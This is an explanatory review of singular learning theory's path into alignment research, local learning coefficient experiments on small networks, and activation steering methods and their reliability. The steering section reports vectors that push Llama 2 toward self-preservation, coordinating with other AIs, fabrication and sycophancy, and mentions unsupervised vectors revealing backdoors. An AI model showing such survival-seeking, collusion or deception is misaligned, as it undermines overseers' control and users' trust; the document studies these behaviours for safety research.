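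Deliberately adding random noise to SGD makes it easier to analyze mathematically. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that SGD with this added noise drifts from less singular to more singular regions, as one would expect from SLT, and that the pull becomes extremely strong near the more singular ones. But the result concerns movement among weights that already minimize the loss, and it is still unclear whether something similar happens among weights that only nearly minimize it.

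Other researchers avoid the problem by treating the region around a trained network's weights as its own small Bayesian model, as *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) does. They can then study the geometry of that region regardless of how the network was trained, but this doesn't explain why gradient descent reached those weights.

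## How singular learning theory reached alignment research, 2020 to 2023

Watanabe set out the main theorems of singular learning theory in a 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, and published a second textbook in 2018. Few people outside Japan worked on the subject, and Murfet recalled on AXRP's episode 31 (2024) that when he took it up, the field was mostly Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators. Statisticians did use the theory's WBIC, Watanabe's replacement for the BIC in singular models.

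Deep learning researchers largely ignored singular learning theory. Carroll (2023), in *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, blames its difficult algebraic geometry, and adds that the theory describes Bayesian learning, whereas developers use SGD. In October 2020, a group of mathematicians and statisticians in Melbourne invited deep learning researchers to reconsider the theory. Three years later, there was a nonprofit devoted to applying it to alignment.

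### The Melbourne group

Murfet had spent many years on geometry related to string theory, and then on logic. He began to take deep learning seriously after AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and an early paper on scaling laws, the regular way networks improve as they and their datasets grow. He had already opened Watanabe's 2009 book once and put it away, having decided that geometry couldn't possibly be useful for statistics, but he eventually went back to it.

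Murfet, the statistician Susan Wei and four others explained the theory in the 2020 paper "Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good" and tested one of its practical claims, that averaging predictions over many settings of the weights beats using the single best setting. They trained small networks, froze everything except the last two layers, and sampled many settings of the remaining 18 weights. Even this partial averaging improved predictions on new data. When they assumed a bell curve instead of sampling, the errors were at least ten times as large as with the other methods. But nobody can compute the full average for a large network, so the result was of limited use to developers.

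Murfet's group also ran a weekly seminar on Watanabe's work through metauni, an online community that meets on Discord and in the game platform Roblox. The seminar was still on metauni's schedule for May 2025, under the title "Singularities are knowledge". Liam Carroll, one of Murfet's students, finished a master's thesis on phase transitions in neural networks in October 2021. A year later, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts finished another master's thesis, on how different weights can give the same function. Murfet says that Farrugia-Roberts cared more about alignment than anyone else around him, and that they talked about it often.

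### A question by email

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had a background in mathematics, emailed Murfet to ask what singular learning theory could contribute to alignment. Murfet didn't get round to the first email. Gietelink Oldenziel kept trying, and Murfet eventually told him he didn't think the theory was useful for alignment. The alignment research Murfet found easiest to understand, such as Vanessa Kosoy's, seemed to have little to do with statistics.

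On AXRP, Murfet gave two reasons for changing his mind. He had read Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, on controlling machines, and thought the problem was serious but not urgent because AI didn't work. He later came to believe that AI would work, but he didn't connect the two beliefs until Gietelink Oldenziel's questions forced him to.

The other reason concerned his career. Murfet saw mathematics as a wall that people build together, and thought he could add a brick that might otherwise arrive decades later. If a machine will soon be able to do the same work in 20 seconds for five cents of electricity, there is much less point in adding the brick early. He already found the mathematics of learning machines more motivating than his earlier research.

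Murfet also needed a version of the alignment problem that a mathematician could work on. He found one in Soares's argument that an AI's capabilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour. In his restatement, some patterns, such as arithmetic, explain a huge number of examples, and a network may learn them more deeply than the patterns developers add to make it behave well. When the data change, the shallower patterns may break first. Alignment then depends partly on how structure in data becomes structure in a network, which learning theory can study. Murfet acknowledged in 2024 that this account didn't yet have much support.

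### Algebraic geometry for forum readers

Jesse Hoogland, a physics graduate, wrote *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* while in the same MATS group as Lang, with Hubinger as his mentor. He drew on Carroll's thesis and the metauni seminars, and Murfet and Gietelink Oldenziel commented on his draft.

Hoogland started from an idea familiar to forum readers, that networks generalize well when training ends in a flat basin of the loss. He asked them to picture valleys instead, with rivers of equally good parameter settings running along the bottom. The points that matter most are singularities, such as places where rivers cross.

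Near the end, Hoogland apologized for the clickbait in his introduction and conceded that ordinary flatness is probably a useful guide too. His biggest doubt was whether Bayesian inference has much to do with SGD. He also called the objection that ReLU networks aren't analytic "unimportant", which was too quick, since Watanabe's theorem requires an analytic loss. Readers could still learn from the post what the theory claimed and where it might fail. LessWrong's topic page, *Singular Learning Theory*, lists it with several other introductory posts, including an interview with Murfet.

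Carroll's own sequence followed in June 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund paid him to turn his thesis into forum posts, and Murfet edited them. Readers needed only basic Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus. Carroll explained phase transitions using two-layer networks small enough to analyse completely. He warned that although Watanabe had proved the core theorems, their meaning for modern deep learning and alignment was "still speculative".

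One reader wondered whether the mathematics of singular learning theory was necessary, since computers store weights as a finite number of bits and one could instead count how many settings of those bits compute each function. With 10 bits there are 1,024 settings. If 512 of them compute function f and only 2 compute function g, a random setting is 256 times as likely to give f. The reader defined a function's complexity as N log 2 − log(number of settings), where N is the number of bits, which gives 0.69 for f and 6.24 for g.

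This count makes it much easier to see why learning might favour some functions over others. But the count for any one function doesn't depend on the amount of data, so it leaves out the log n term in Watanabe's formula.

Another reader thought Carroll was unfair to suggest that older theories only count parameters, since one well-known measure, the VC dimension, depends on how many different behaviours a model can produce. The reader agreed that the VC dimension also fails to explain why neural networks generalize.

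### The Berkeley workshop

Carroll timed his posts for a two-week workshop that began on 19 June 2023. According to its announcement, *Singularities against the Singularity*, the workshop was meant to familiarize alignment researchers with the theory, start collaborations and develop new tools. The first week was an online course covering thermodynamics, algebraic geometry and singular learning theory, with introductions to alignment and interpretability. Participants then met in Berkeley for research talks and a weekend of programming.

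One of the speakers was Shaowei Lin, who had written his doctoral thesis on the theory in 2011. The Topos Institute, a mathematics research institute in Berkeley, streamed the first week for free. In the institute's notice, *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) argued that alignment would benefit from understanding the knowledge inside an AI system and how it forms, but said this wouldn't solve the problem on its own.

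Filan, the host of AXRP, took a week off to listen. He had heard about the theory from several people, including Pope, who brought it up in their interview about shard theory. The recordings are more than 20 hours long and include Filan asking what he calls basic questions.

### The agenda of July 2023

By mid-2023, Murfet had outlined an analogy with developmental biology. Biologists learn about an animal by following it from embryo to adult, and researchers might learn about a network by following its training. Gietelink Oldenziel, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and some of Murfet's students developed the idea further. On 12 July, soon after the workshop, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a research agenda.

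Most interpretability researchers searched trained networks for circuits, groups of connected parts that carry out a particular job. Developmental interpretability would instead study, one at a time, the phase transitions in which such structures form. The post gave three reasons to focus on transitions: researchers had already reported them in several networks, sudden changes should be easy to detect, and similar transitions might occur in many different networks.

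Hoogland and colleagues credit Naomi Saphra, in a footnote, with having already proposed much the same idea of studying networks during training. They added the emphasis on phase transitions as singular learning theory defines them, and conjectured that most of the sudden changes people had seen in training were transitions of this kind. One obvious difficulty, which they acknowledged, is that a training run follows a single setting of the weights, like one particle, and physicists don't speak of one particle changing phase. They still expected changes during training to be linked to these phase transitions, because the geometry of the loss influences both SGD and the Bayesian posterior.

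For alignment, the most modest goal was to tell people who test AI systems when something had changed during training and which weights to examine. Ideally, developers could stop a run when a dangerous capability or a misaligned value began to form. The post also listed four ways the agenda could fail:

- Only a small fraction of the important structures might form in phase transitions.
- Transitions might happen almost constantly, with no good way to pick out the important ones.
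- Each might involve most of the network, so that researchers would have to interpret the whole thing again every time.
- The structures might be so isolated from each other that understanding them separately wouldn't explain the finished network.

These are useful because experiments could show that any of them was true. Hoogland and colleagues gave themselves six months to check the basic ideas on a range of examples.

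Wentworth thought they had undersold the case for studying transitions. Between transitions a network changes slowly, so people can predict where its behaviour is heading and prepare, but at a transition those predictions fail. This is a good reason to want advance warning of transitions, but the agenda didn't promise it. When another reader asked whether the method could detect a transition before it happened, Murfet said that in a toy model, a transition under way was visible in the learning coefficient earlier than in the loss. He didn't know whether that would be early enough to catch a structure as it started to form.

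Kosoy later reviewed the post for LessWrong and called the agenda one of the most interesting in alignment. She would have made generalization central, which matters whether or not a network learns in jumps. She thought the theory did not explain how Bayesian inference relates to SGD or some other practical algorithm, or what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models.

### The founding of Timaeus

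Timaeus, a new organization planned since June, announced its launch in October 2023. Hoogland became executive director. Van Wingerden, a physics graduate who had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm, ran operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel handled strategy and outreach. Murfet stayed at the University of Melbourne and set the scientific direction. The organization is named after the dialogue in which Plato matches the elements to regular solids. The founders said Plato was wrong about the elements but liked his idea that mathematics could explain nature.

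The partnership gave Murfet and his colleagues grants, people to write code and run experiments, and an urgent application for their mathematics. Murfet knew how to supervise students and lead a research group, but he called building a scientific institution "a next-level problem" and asked forum readers for advice. Alignment researchers gained precise definitions and theorems, though they had to learn the theorems' assumptions.

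The comments under the announcement show why the definitions were needed. One commenter asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur when realistic networks are trained. Many networks have an S-shaped loss curve, in which loss falls slowly, then quickly, then levels off, but this doesn't necessarily indicate a phase transition in the physics sense. Murfet distinguished between a sudden shift in the Bayesian posterior as data accumulate and a training run's move from one solution to another after staying near the first for a while.

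He argued that, with enough data, the second kind has a matching Bayesian transition as long as the later solution has the higher learning coefficient. If the later solution were both simpler and more accurate, the posterior would favour it from the start, so no transition would occur. Researchers could therefore look for evidence by estimating the coefficient before and after a change. Murfet said nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in realistic networks, though he was reasonably confident they existed. The commenter wished people would say which meaning of "phase transition" they intended.

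In its first progress update, in February 2024, Timaeus described the two main uncertainties it had started with. The first was whether singular learning theory was useful in deep learning at all. Nobody knew whether researchers could estimate quantities such as the learning coefficient for large enough networks, or whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models, especially language models. Murfet and colleagues had sampled 18 weights in 2020, while even a small language model has millions. The second was how often structure forms in phase transitions and whether researchers could detect those transitions. Timaeus reported that its first experiments had made it substantially more confident on both points.

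The founders also worried that a better theory of learning could help companies build more powerful AI. Timaeus decided project by project whether to publish, and judged that its projects at the time posed no significant risk of this kind.

### Keeping the two fields in contact

Timaeus had no central office at first, and its members worked together through online seminars and a Discord server. They published devinterp, a Python package with introductory notebooks, so that other researchers could use their methods without writing the code from scratch. They also gave talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

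Meetings continued after Berkeley. A four-day workshop in Amsterdam in September 2023, *Machine learning, singularity theory and phase transitions*, began with a day of background talks for people from different disciplines. In November, a conference near Oxford brought in academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. According to *Apply now for the DevInterp 2023 Fall Summit*, attendance, food and lodging were free. In August 2025, Timaeus held ODYSSEY, a five-day conference in Berkeley on theoretical alignment, in partnership with two other research groups, PIBBSS and Simplex.

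Murfet also presented the programme to mathematicians, including at a 2024 seminar, *Phase transitions in learning machines*, hosted by a Max Planck institute. In early 2025 he left academia to become Timaeus's director of research, as he explains in MATS's profile *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*. That November he, Wei and the mathematician Geordie Williamson organized a programme on the mathematics of AI safety at the University of Sydney. They said that many mathematicians wanted to contribute to the field but lacked "a clear entry point".

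## Experiments on how neural networks develop in training, 2023 to 2024

Researchers needed a way to estimate λ before they could test singular learning theory on trained networks. In August 2023, Lau and colleagues published a method for estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is λ near a particular set of trained weights. Over the next fourteen months, overlapping groups from the University of Melbourne and Timaeus used this method to follow several small networks through training.

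### Estimating the local learning coefficient

The estimator nudges the trained weights at random and measures how much worse the network gets. If the network tolerates many kinds of nudge, its solution is degenerate and λ is low. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start at the trained weights w* and take a small gradient step, using a random batch of examples.
2. In the same step, add random noise and a pull back towards w*.
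3. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, discard the early samples if necessary, and average the loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by n/log n, where n is the number of examples.

λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss near w* − loss at w*)

With a million examples, n/log n is about 72,000, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72.

The factor n/log n comes from the free energy, which near w* is roughly nL(w*) + λ log n. Watanabe had shown that the average of nL over sampled weights approximates the free energy if the sampler treats the n examples as if there were only n/log n of them. Subtracting nL(w*) and dividing by log n then leaves λ.

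A weight w that raises the loss by w² adds 1/2 to the estimate, one that raises it by w⁴ adds 1/4, and one that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

The estimate depends on settings that researchers choose. If the steps are too small or too few, the samples don't spread out enough and the estimate is too low. If the steps are too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or crash the calculation. If the pull toward w* is weak, the weights can move to a nearby solution with lower loss, which can make the estimate negative, although the true λ is always positive. A very strong pull keeps the weights so close to w* that the loss hardly affects their movement. Lau and colleagues recommend tracking the loss and sampling until it stops rising.

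The theory also defines the LLC only at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. A network in the middle of training usually isn't at one, so the sampler might continue training it. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) got stable estimates throughout training by using a strong enough pull, but they say why this works is an open problem.

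### Checks against known values

Deep linear networks multiply their input by several matrices in turn. This is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, but the weights are redundant in complicated ways. A theorem published in 2024 gives the exact learning coefficient of these networks, and Lau and colleagues used it to check their estimator in a later version of their paper. They randomly generated more than 500 deep linear networks, with about 1,000 to 100 million weights each, and the estimates closely matched the exact values.

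The sampler needed separate tuning for each size of network. The largest networks needed five times as many steps as the smallest, and each step had to be 25 times smaller. Some runs failed even after this tuning.

Nobody knows the exact local learning coefficient (LLC) of most networks, so Lau and colleagues compared estimates between similar networks. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum, which carries part of each training step over into the next. Training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it was no use for comparing them. The LLC estimates differed, and the settings that produced a lower LLC also produced higher accuracy on new images.

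Later work has improved the sampling, but it still needs tuning. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared several samplers on deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights. The best two adapt the step size to each weight. They ranked networks correctly by complexity at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate estimates, so a ranking may be correct even if the estimates behind it are inaccurate.

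*Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 for a whole network after careful calibration, but 157 ± 57 with settings carried over instead of tuned. An estimate for a single inactive unit was negative, which makes the method look unreliable for very small parts of a network. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (August 2026) notes that there is still no theorem guaranteeing that the sampler converges.

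The coefficient also depends on how large a region counts as "local". *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that a region's coefficient is the lowest of any point in it, so widening the region can lower the coefficient. The experiments below therefore rely mainly on differences between estimates made in the same way, and much less on any single value.

### Polygons in a toy model

Chen and colleagues applied the LLC (λ) to their tiny network, which compresses six numbers into two. Each input has a pair of weights that can be plotted as an arrow, and the tips of the arrows form a polygon. When the polygon is a pentagon, the network represents only five of the six inputs. A hexagon requires specific values for three more parameters, two weights and a bias. Each adds 1/2 to λ, raising it from 7 to 8.5.

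During SGD training on 1,000 examples, the network's loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. Each drop came with a jump in the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC), a pattern the researchers called "opposing staircases". The jumps in the LLC indicate that the network improved by moving to more complex solutions, which the loss curve alone does not show.

Chen and colleagues could check these changes without using the LLC. They had calculated the exact loss of each polygon, so they could match it to a flat part of the loss curve and watch the arrows rearrange. This is the most complete check in the four studies, but it is only possible because the network is so small. They also started one set of runs near a square so that training would pass through several solutions. The LLC estimates for the most degenerate solutions were negative, but still in the right order.

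Complexity (λ) and loss alone can't predict the route SGD takes in training. SGD moved from the pentagon to a variant with λ = 8.5 and a loss of about 0.062, even though the hexagon has the same λ and a loss of only 0.048.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues studied in-context learning, in which a model uses information from earlier in its input without any change to its weights. They trained two transformers, a language model with about 3 million weights and a model with about 50,000 weights that solved regression problems. Each input to the regression model contained pairs of numbers x and y that followed a linear rule, with some noise, and the model had to predict the next y. The rule was different for each input, so the model had to work it out from the examples.

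The language model consists mainly of attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. An induction head finds an earlier appearance of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. If a text mentions "Dursley" once, an induction head helps the model complete the name the next time. Induction heads usually rely on another head that attends to the previous token.

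The researchers estimated the LLC throughout training and looked for plateaus in the curve, where it briefly stopped rising or falling. These plateaus divided each run into five stages.

| Model | Training steps | Change the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Uses word position; learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
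| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads and starts learning in context |
| Language | After 17,000 | None |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns to guess zero, the best guess without using the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights shrink to zero |
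| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continue and spread |
| Regression | After 320,000 | None |

The language model's loss curve doesn't clearly show these boundaries. The regression model's loss curve shows two of its four, so the local learning coefficient (LLC) added less information there. Ordinary measures of curvature missed three of the four.

Hoogland and colleagues measured the changes in behaviour and structure separately from the LLC, and took some of their measures from earlier research on induction heads, so the match between these changes and the boundaries is fairly convincing. But they drew the boundaries first and then searched for changes that coincided with them, which makes a match easier to find. A stricter test would fix the list of changes beforehand. The position of the boundaries also depends on how much the researchers smooth the LLC curve and how flat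 it must be to count as a plateau.

The stages were quite consistent across training runs from different random starts. All five language models went through the first four stages, although three of them split the last stage further. All five regression models went through the same five stages. Estimating the LLC for the main language run took around 200 hours on one graphics processor, which is a long time for a model this small.

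The researchers found that changes in degeneracy coincide with changes in the model. They leave the question of whether one causes the other to future work, so the word "drives" in the paper's title is stronger than their evidence supports.

### How attention heads specialize

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues adapted the LLC estimator to show which part of a network is changing, which a single LLC for the whole network can't do. They nudged only the weights of one attention head and measured the loss on different kinds of text. The resulting value measures how much information a head's weights hold about a particular kind of text.

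"Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient" (2024) studied the same kind of language model as Hoogland and colleagues. The model's attention heads had similar local learning coefficient (LLC) curves early in training, but the curves later diverged. A clustering algorithm sorted the heads by the shapes of their curves, and the groups matched the types the researchers had identified from the heads' behaviour, such as induction heads and heads that memorize common sequences. In the second layer, heads with a higher LLC had generally memorized more sequences, while those with a lower LLC followed simple rules, such as matching brackets.

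The two induction heads had almost the same LLC at the end of training, but one had a much higher LLC than the other when measured on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code, and tested this by removing each head in turn. Removing the head with the higher LLC on code mostly hurt the model's predictions involving punctuation and special characters. This is better evidence than a match found afterwards, because the LLC led to a specific prediction that another method could have contradicted.

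The refined LLC also helped Wang and colleagues find a new circuit. They used a one-layer transformer to generate text with only fairly simple patterns, and compared each head's LLC on this text with its LLC on ordinary text. The two values began to diverge around the third stage of training. The researchers inferred that heads in different layers had started working together on longer sequences, and other interpretability methods supported this.

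Wang and colleagues trust the order of the attention heads by estimated local learning coefficient more than the estimates themselves. They cite *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) for accurate estimates where the true value is known, but nobody knows the true value for these transformers.

### Generalization and gradient descent

The ResNet18 results link a low LLC to good performance on new data, but they don't explain the link. A high learning rate, for instance, might cause both. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) questioned whether the theory explains generalization at all.

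Part of the objection is that the explanation is circular. The theory implies that Bayesian learning favours solutions with a low λ. But λ measures how easily a particular network can represent a solution, so this amounts to saying that the network favours solutions it can easily represent. It doesn't explain why these solutions should also be simple in the ordinary sense or work well on new data. Lau and colleagues accepted this point and constructed their one-weight model, in which a random lookup table counts as simpler than the identity function, partly in response.

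A commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* acknowledged that several mathematical points were still open, but was no longer motivated to settle them because they felt the theory had removed enough of the mystery. The commenter also connected a network's test error to λ and another quantity from Watanabe's theory, but only by assuming some relation between the Bayesian posterior and SGD, which is one of the things critics wanted researchers to show.

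Another reply, *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, proposed a table comparing what people want from the theory with what it currently provides. Foré agreed that Skalse's suggested solution was closer to how people do deep learning in practice, but argued that it could still count as learning theory for singular models even though it didn't focus on λ. This argument defends the wider subject more than it defends the LLC. Skalse seems right that a preference for low λ doesn't explain generalization without a further argument about which solutions have a low λ.

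Kosoy's review of the original agenda had raised similar reservations about generalization and how Bayesian inference relates to SGD. The experiments showed that a quantity from the Bayesian theory is useful for studying networks trained by gradient descent, but not that gradient descent follows the theory's rules. Chen and colleagues found a case where it didn't.

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* notes that even if developers used Bayesian learning, the error in Watanabe's formula could be very large for a big network with a finite dataset.

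Suppose the excess loss from a weight w is w⁴ + 0.0001w². Very close to zero the second term is larger, so the exact λ is 1/2. With a million examples, the sampler typically reaches values of w around 0.06, where the first term is more than 30 times as large as the second, so the estimate is about 1/4. This describes the network's behaviour at that amount of data better than the exact value does, but it is no longer an estimate of the λ in the theorem.

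### What counts as a phase transition

The 2023 agenda had conjectured that most sudden changes in training were phase transitions, but readers disagreed about what the term meant and why it mattered. *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, a discussion of the theory between the forum users kave and Garrett, begins with kave admitting that he didn't really understand why people found phase transitions exciting.

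Chen and colleagues, like Murfet, distinguished transitions in the Bayesian posterior from transitions in a training run, which they called dynamical. Their analysis suggested that the dynamical transitions they saw had Bayesian counterparts, with two possible exceptions.

The transformer results are harder to describe in these terms. Hoogland and colleagues expected changes in larger models to be more gradual, and one stage of the regression model lasted almost 200,000 steps. They mostly use the term "developmental stages" and treat the Bayesian theory as an analogy. In a forum post about the work, Carroll called the stages "discrete", and Lau and colleagues cite the work as an example of detecting phase transitions.

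The LLC also fell in some stages. The regression model's LLC dropped sharply while the model kept improving on typical inputs, which the usual Bayesian transition to a more complex solution can't explain. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the shrinking weights account for part of the fall, since the model's output no longer depended on many of them, but they say there is still no full theory of these stages.

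"Stage" is therefore the safer word for what researchers have seen in transformers. The older term, "phase transition", is still in use. In September 2026, Levine applied it to sudden jumps in the estimated LLC.

The method's value for safety depends on which changes during training it can detect. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to appear as separate stages in the LLC of a whole network. In their language model, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to connect with each other during the second stage, before this had any measurable effect on the model's predictions. A dangerous capability that formed in a small part of a network might be just as hard to notice, unless researchers already knew which part to examine.

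## How well activation steering works

Turner and colleagues made each steering vector for GPT-2-XL from a single pair of prompts, and had to try various pairs to find ones that worked. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Turner and Hubinger both worked on this version, which became the one other researchers tested most closely.

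### Averaging over many pairs

Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) uses multiple-choice questions with two answers, A and B. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The researchers run the model on the question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour they want and once by the other letter. They record the activations at the letter, subtract the second set from the first, and average over all N questions:

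v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, desired answer) − a(question, other answer)]

They then add a multiple of v at every token after the user's prompt.

The difference from a single question reflects the answer's letter as well as the behaviour, because A and B produce different activations. Suppose the difference is a pair of numbers, the first representing the behaviour and the second the letter. A question whose desired answer is A might give (3, 2), and one whose desired answer is B might give (3, −2). Their average is (3, 0), which contains only the behaviour.

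Averaging also reduces accidental differences between questions. If these differences are independent, the noise they leave in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs, so 100 pairs leave a tenth as much noise as one. Braun's 2025 master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (posted online in February 2026), tested how many pairs are enough. For most of 36 behaviours, a vector made from 100 pairs pointed in nearly the same direction as one made from 500.

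Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, using 50 new questions for each. The table shows the average probability that the 13-billion-weight model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour. The instruction was a system prompt (text placed before the conversation) telling the model to show the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Neither | Instruction | Vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
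| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Accepting changes to itself | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Making things up | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Wanting to survive | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Telling users what they want to hear | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Refusing requests | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

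The vector did better than the instruction for four behaviours, and using both did best for five. These are good results for such a simple method, though Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that more effort might have produced better instructions.

They also compared the vector with finetuning, which is further training on examples. GPT-4 rated free-form answers from the 7-billion-weight model. Finetuning increased the behaviour more than the vector did in five of the seven cases, even though the researchers hadn't optimized the finetuning. The vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while finetuning took ten minutes on two.

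### Searching without examples

CAA only works for behaviours that someone has thought of and written questions about. In 2024, Andrew Mack and Turner published an unsupervised method, which needs no examples of the behaviour. They add a random vector of fixed length R at an early layer and use gradient steps to adjust it until it changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible:

maximize ‖h_late(v) − h_late(0)‖, with ‖v‖ = R

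Here h_late(v) is the later layer's activations when v is added, and the bars denote length. Without the limit on v's length, the search could produce larger and larger changes just by making v longer.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the layers in between multiply the first by 5 and the second by 0.1. A vector of length 1 along the first number changes the later activations by 5, while one along the second changes them by 0.1. The search therefore finds the first direction, which the network amplifies and so presumably uses for something. A person has to read the steered model's answers to find out what the direction does. Repeating the search at right angles to the vectors already found produces new candidates.

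The method has uncovered step-by-step reasoning and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off), but it can't be aimed at a chosen behaviour. In one case, researchers trained 32 vectors and only two produced the behaviour they were looking for.

### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors method (2025) automates the construction of steering vectors for chosen traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it needs only a plain-language description of the trait. A language model turns the description into instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, and the model under study answers the same questions with each kind of instruction. The persona vector is the average activation for answers that show the trait minus the average for answers that don't.

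Subtracting the vector can suppress a trait that finetuning has introduced by accident. Developers can also use the vector to measure a trait without changing anything. The score is the length of the projection of the activations h onto the vector v, h·v/‖v‖. If v = (3, 4) and a model's average activations are (2, 1), the score is (6 + 4)/5 = 2. If the average moves to (5, 5) during finetuning, the score rises to 7, which shows developers that the trait is getting stronger.

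Anthropic also used these scores to screen training data. The developer scores the dataset's answers and the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the dataset's answers score much higher, training on them will probably strengthen the trait, so the developer can inspect or remove them before training. The method only covers traits that someone has thought to describe, and a high score may have an innocent cause, such as a story with a cruel character.

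Other researchers have made ten vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality trait, such as extraversion, and combined them by addition.

### Reliability

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of CAA on each question separately, because an average can hide many failures. It used 40 datasets and two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

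They took the model's score for the desired answer, before softmax turns scores into probabilities, and subtracted its score for the other answer. They calculated this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the "steerability". If the difference is −1 at strength −1, 0.5 at strength 0 and 2 at strength 1, the steerability is 1.5. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the desired answer.

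If half the questions in a dataset have a slope of 3 and the other half −1, the average is 1, and steering appears to work. Tan and colleagues found several datasets in which almost half the questions had negative slopes. Braun later found that steering pushed Llama 2 7B Chat the wrong way on about a third of all questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. A push in the wrong direction doesn't always change the answer, because the desired answer can lose some probability and still be the more likely one. But a developer relying on steering for safety would need far fewer failures.

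Tan and colleagues also tested whether vectors still work when the prompt changes, for example when a user tells the model to show the behaviour or to avoid it. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts were generally easy to steer with the new ones. The rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 would mean that the behaviours ranked in exactly the same order. Steering was weaker on average with the new prompts, though, and some vectors that had worked well failed after reasonable changes to the prompt.

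Vectors carried over somewhat better between two prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both. This is unfortunate, because people mostly want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

These results come from multiple-choice questions and two fairly old models, so the exact failure rates may not apply to newer models. According to the forum post *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, better figures are hard to find because researchers usually test a new method on datasets made for it, and often leave out common benchmarks and datasets from earlier work.

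### Why some behaviours are hard to steer

Adding a vector moves every set of activations in the same direction by the same amount, so it can work well only if the model represents the behaviour in roughly the same way for every question. Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were easier to steer in one of the two models they tested tended to be easier in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The difficulty therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour, or on the questions about it, than on the model.

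Braun looked for the cause in the activation differences that go into the average. Suppose two questions about one behaviour give the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1), while two questions about another give (1, 4) and (1, −4). All four have a length of about 4.1. The first pair averages to (4, 0), which is close to both of its members. The second averages to (1, 0), which is short and resembles neither, because the two differences mostly cancel out.

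Cosine similarity measures this agreement. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In the example, it is 0.97 between the first average and each of the vectors averaged, and 0.24 for the second. Across the 36 behaviours, Braun found that higher agreement went with larger steering effects and fewer pushes in the wrong direction. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the easiest behaviours to steer and more than four times as long for the hardest.

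The other predictor was how well the vector's direction separates activations for the two kinds of answer. Braun measured this by dividing the distance between the two groups' averages by their typical spread:

d′ = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √[(variance₁ + variance₂)/2]

Suppose the model's average activations for two kinds of answer are 2 apart along the steering direction. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ (the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation) is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap a lot. Adding a fixed vector can't reliably turn one kind of answer into the other when the groups overlap that much.

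These measurements are useful because a researcher can make them before steering anything. Braun interprets them as evidence that the model doesn't represent some behaviours along a single direction. But the evidence is only correlational, and badly matched questions could produce the same pattern.

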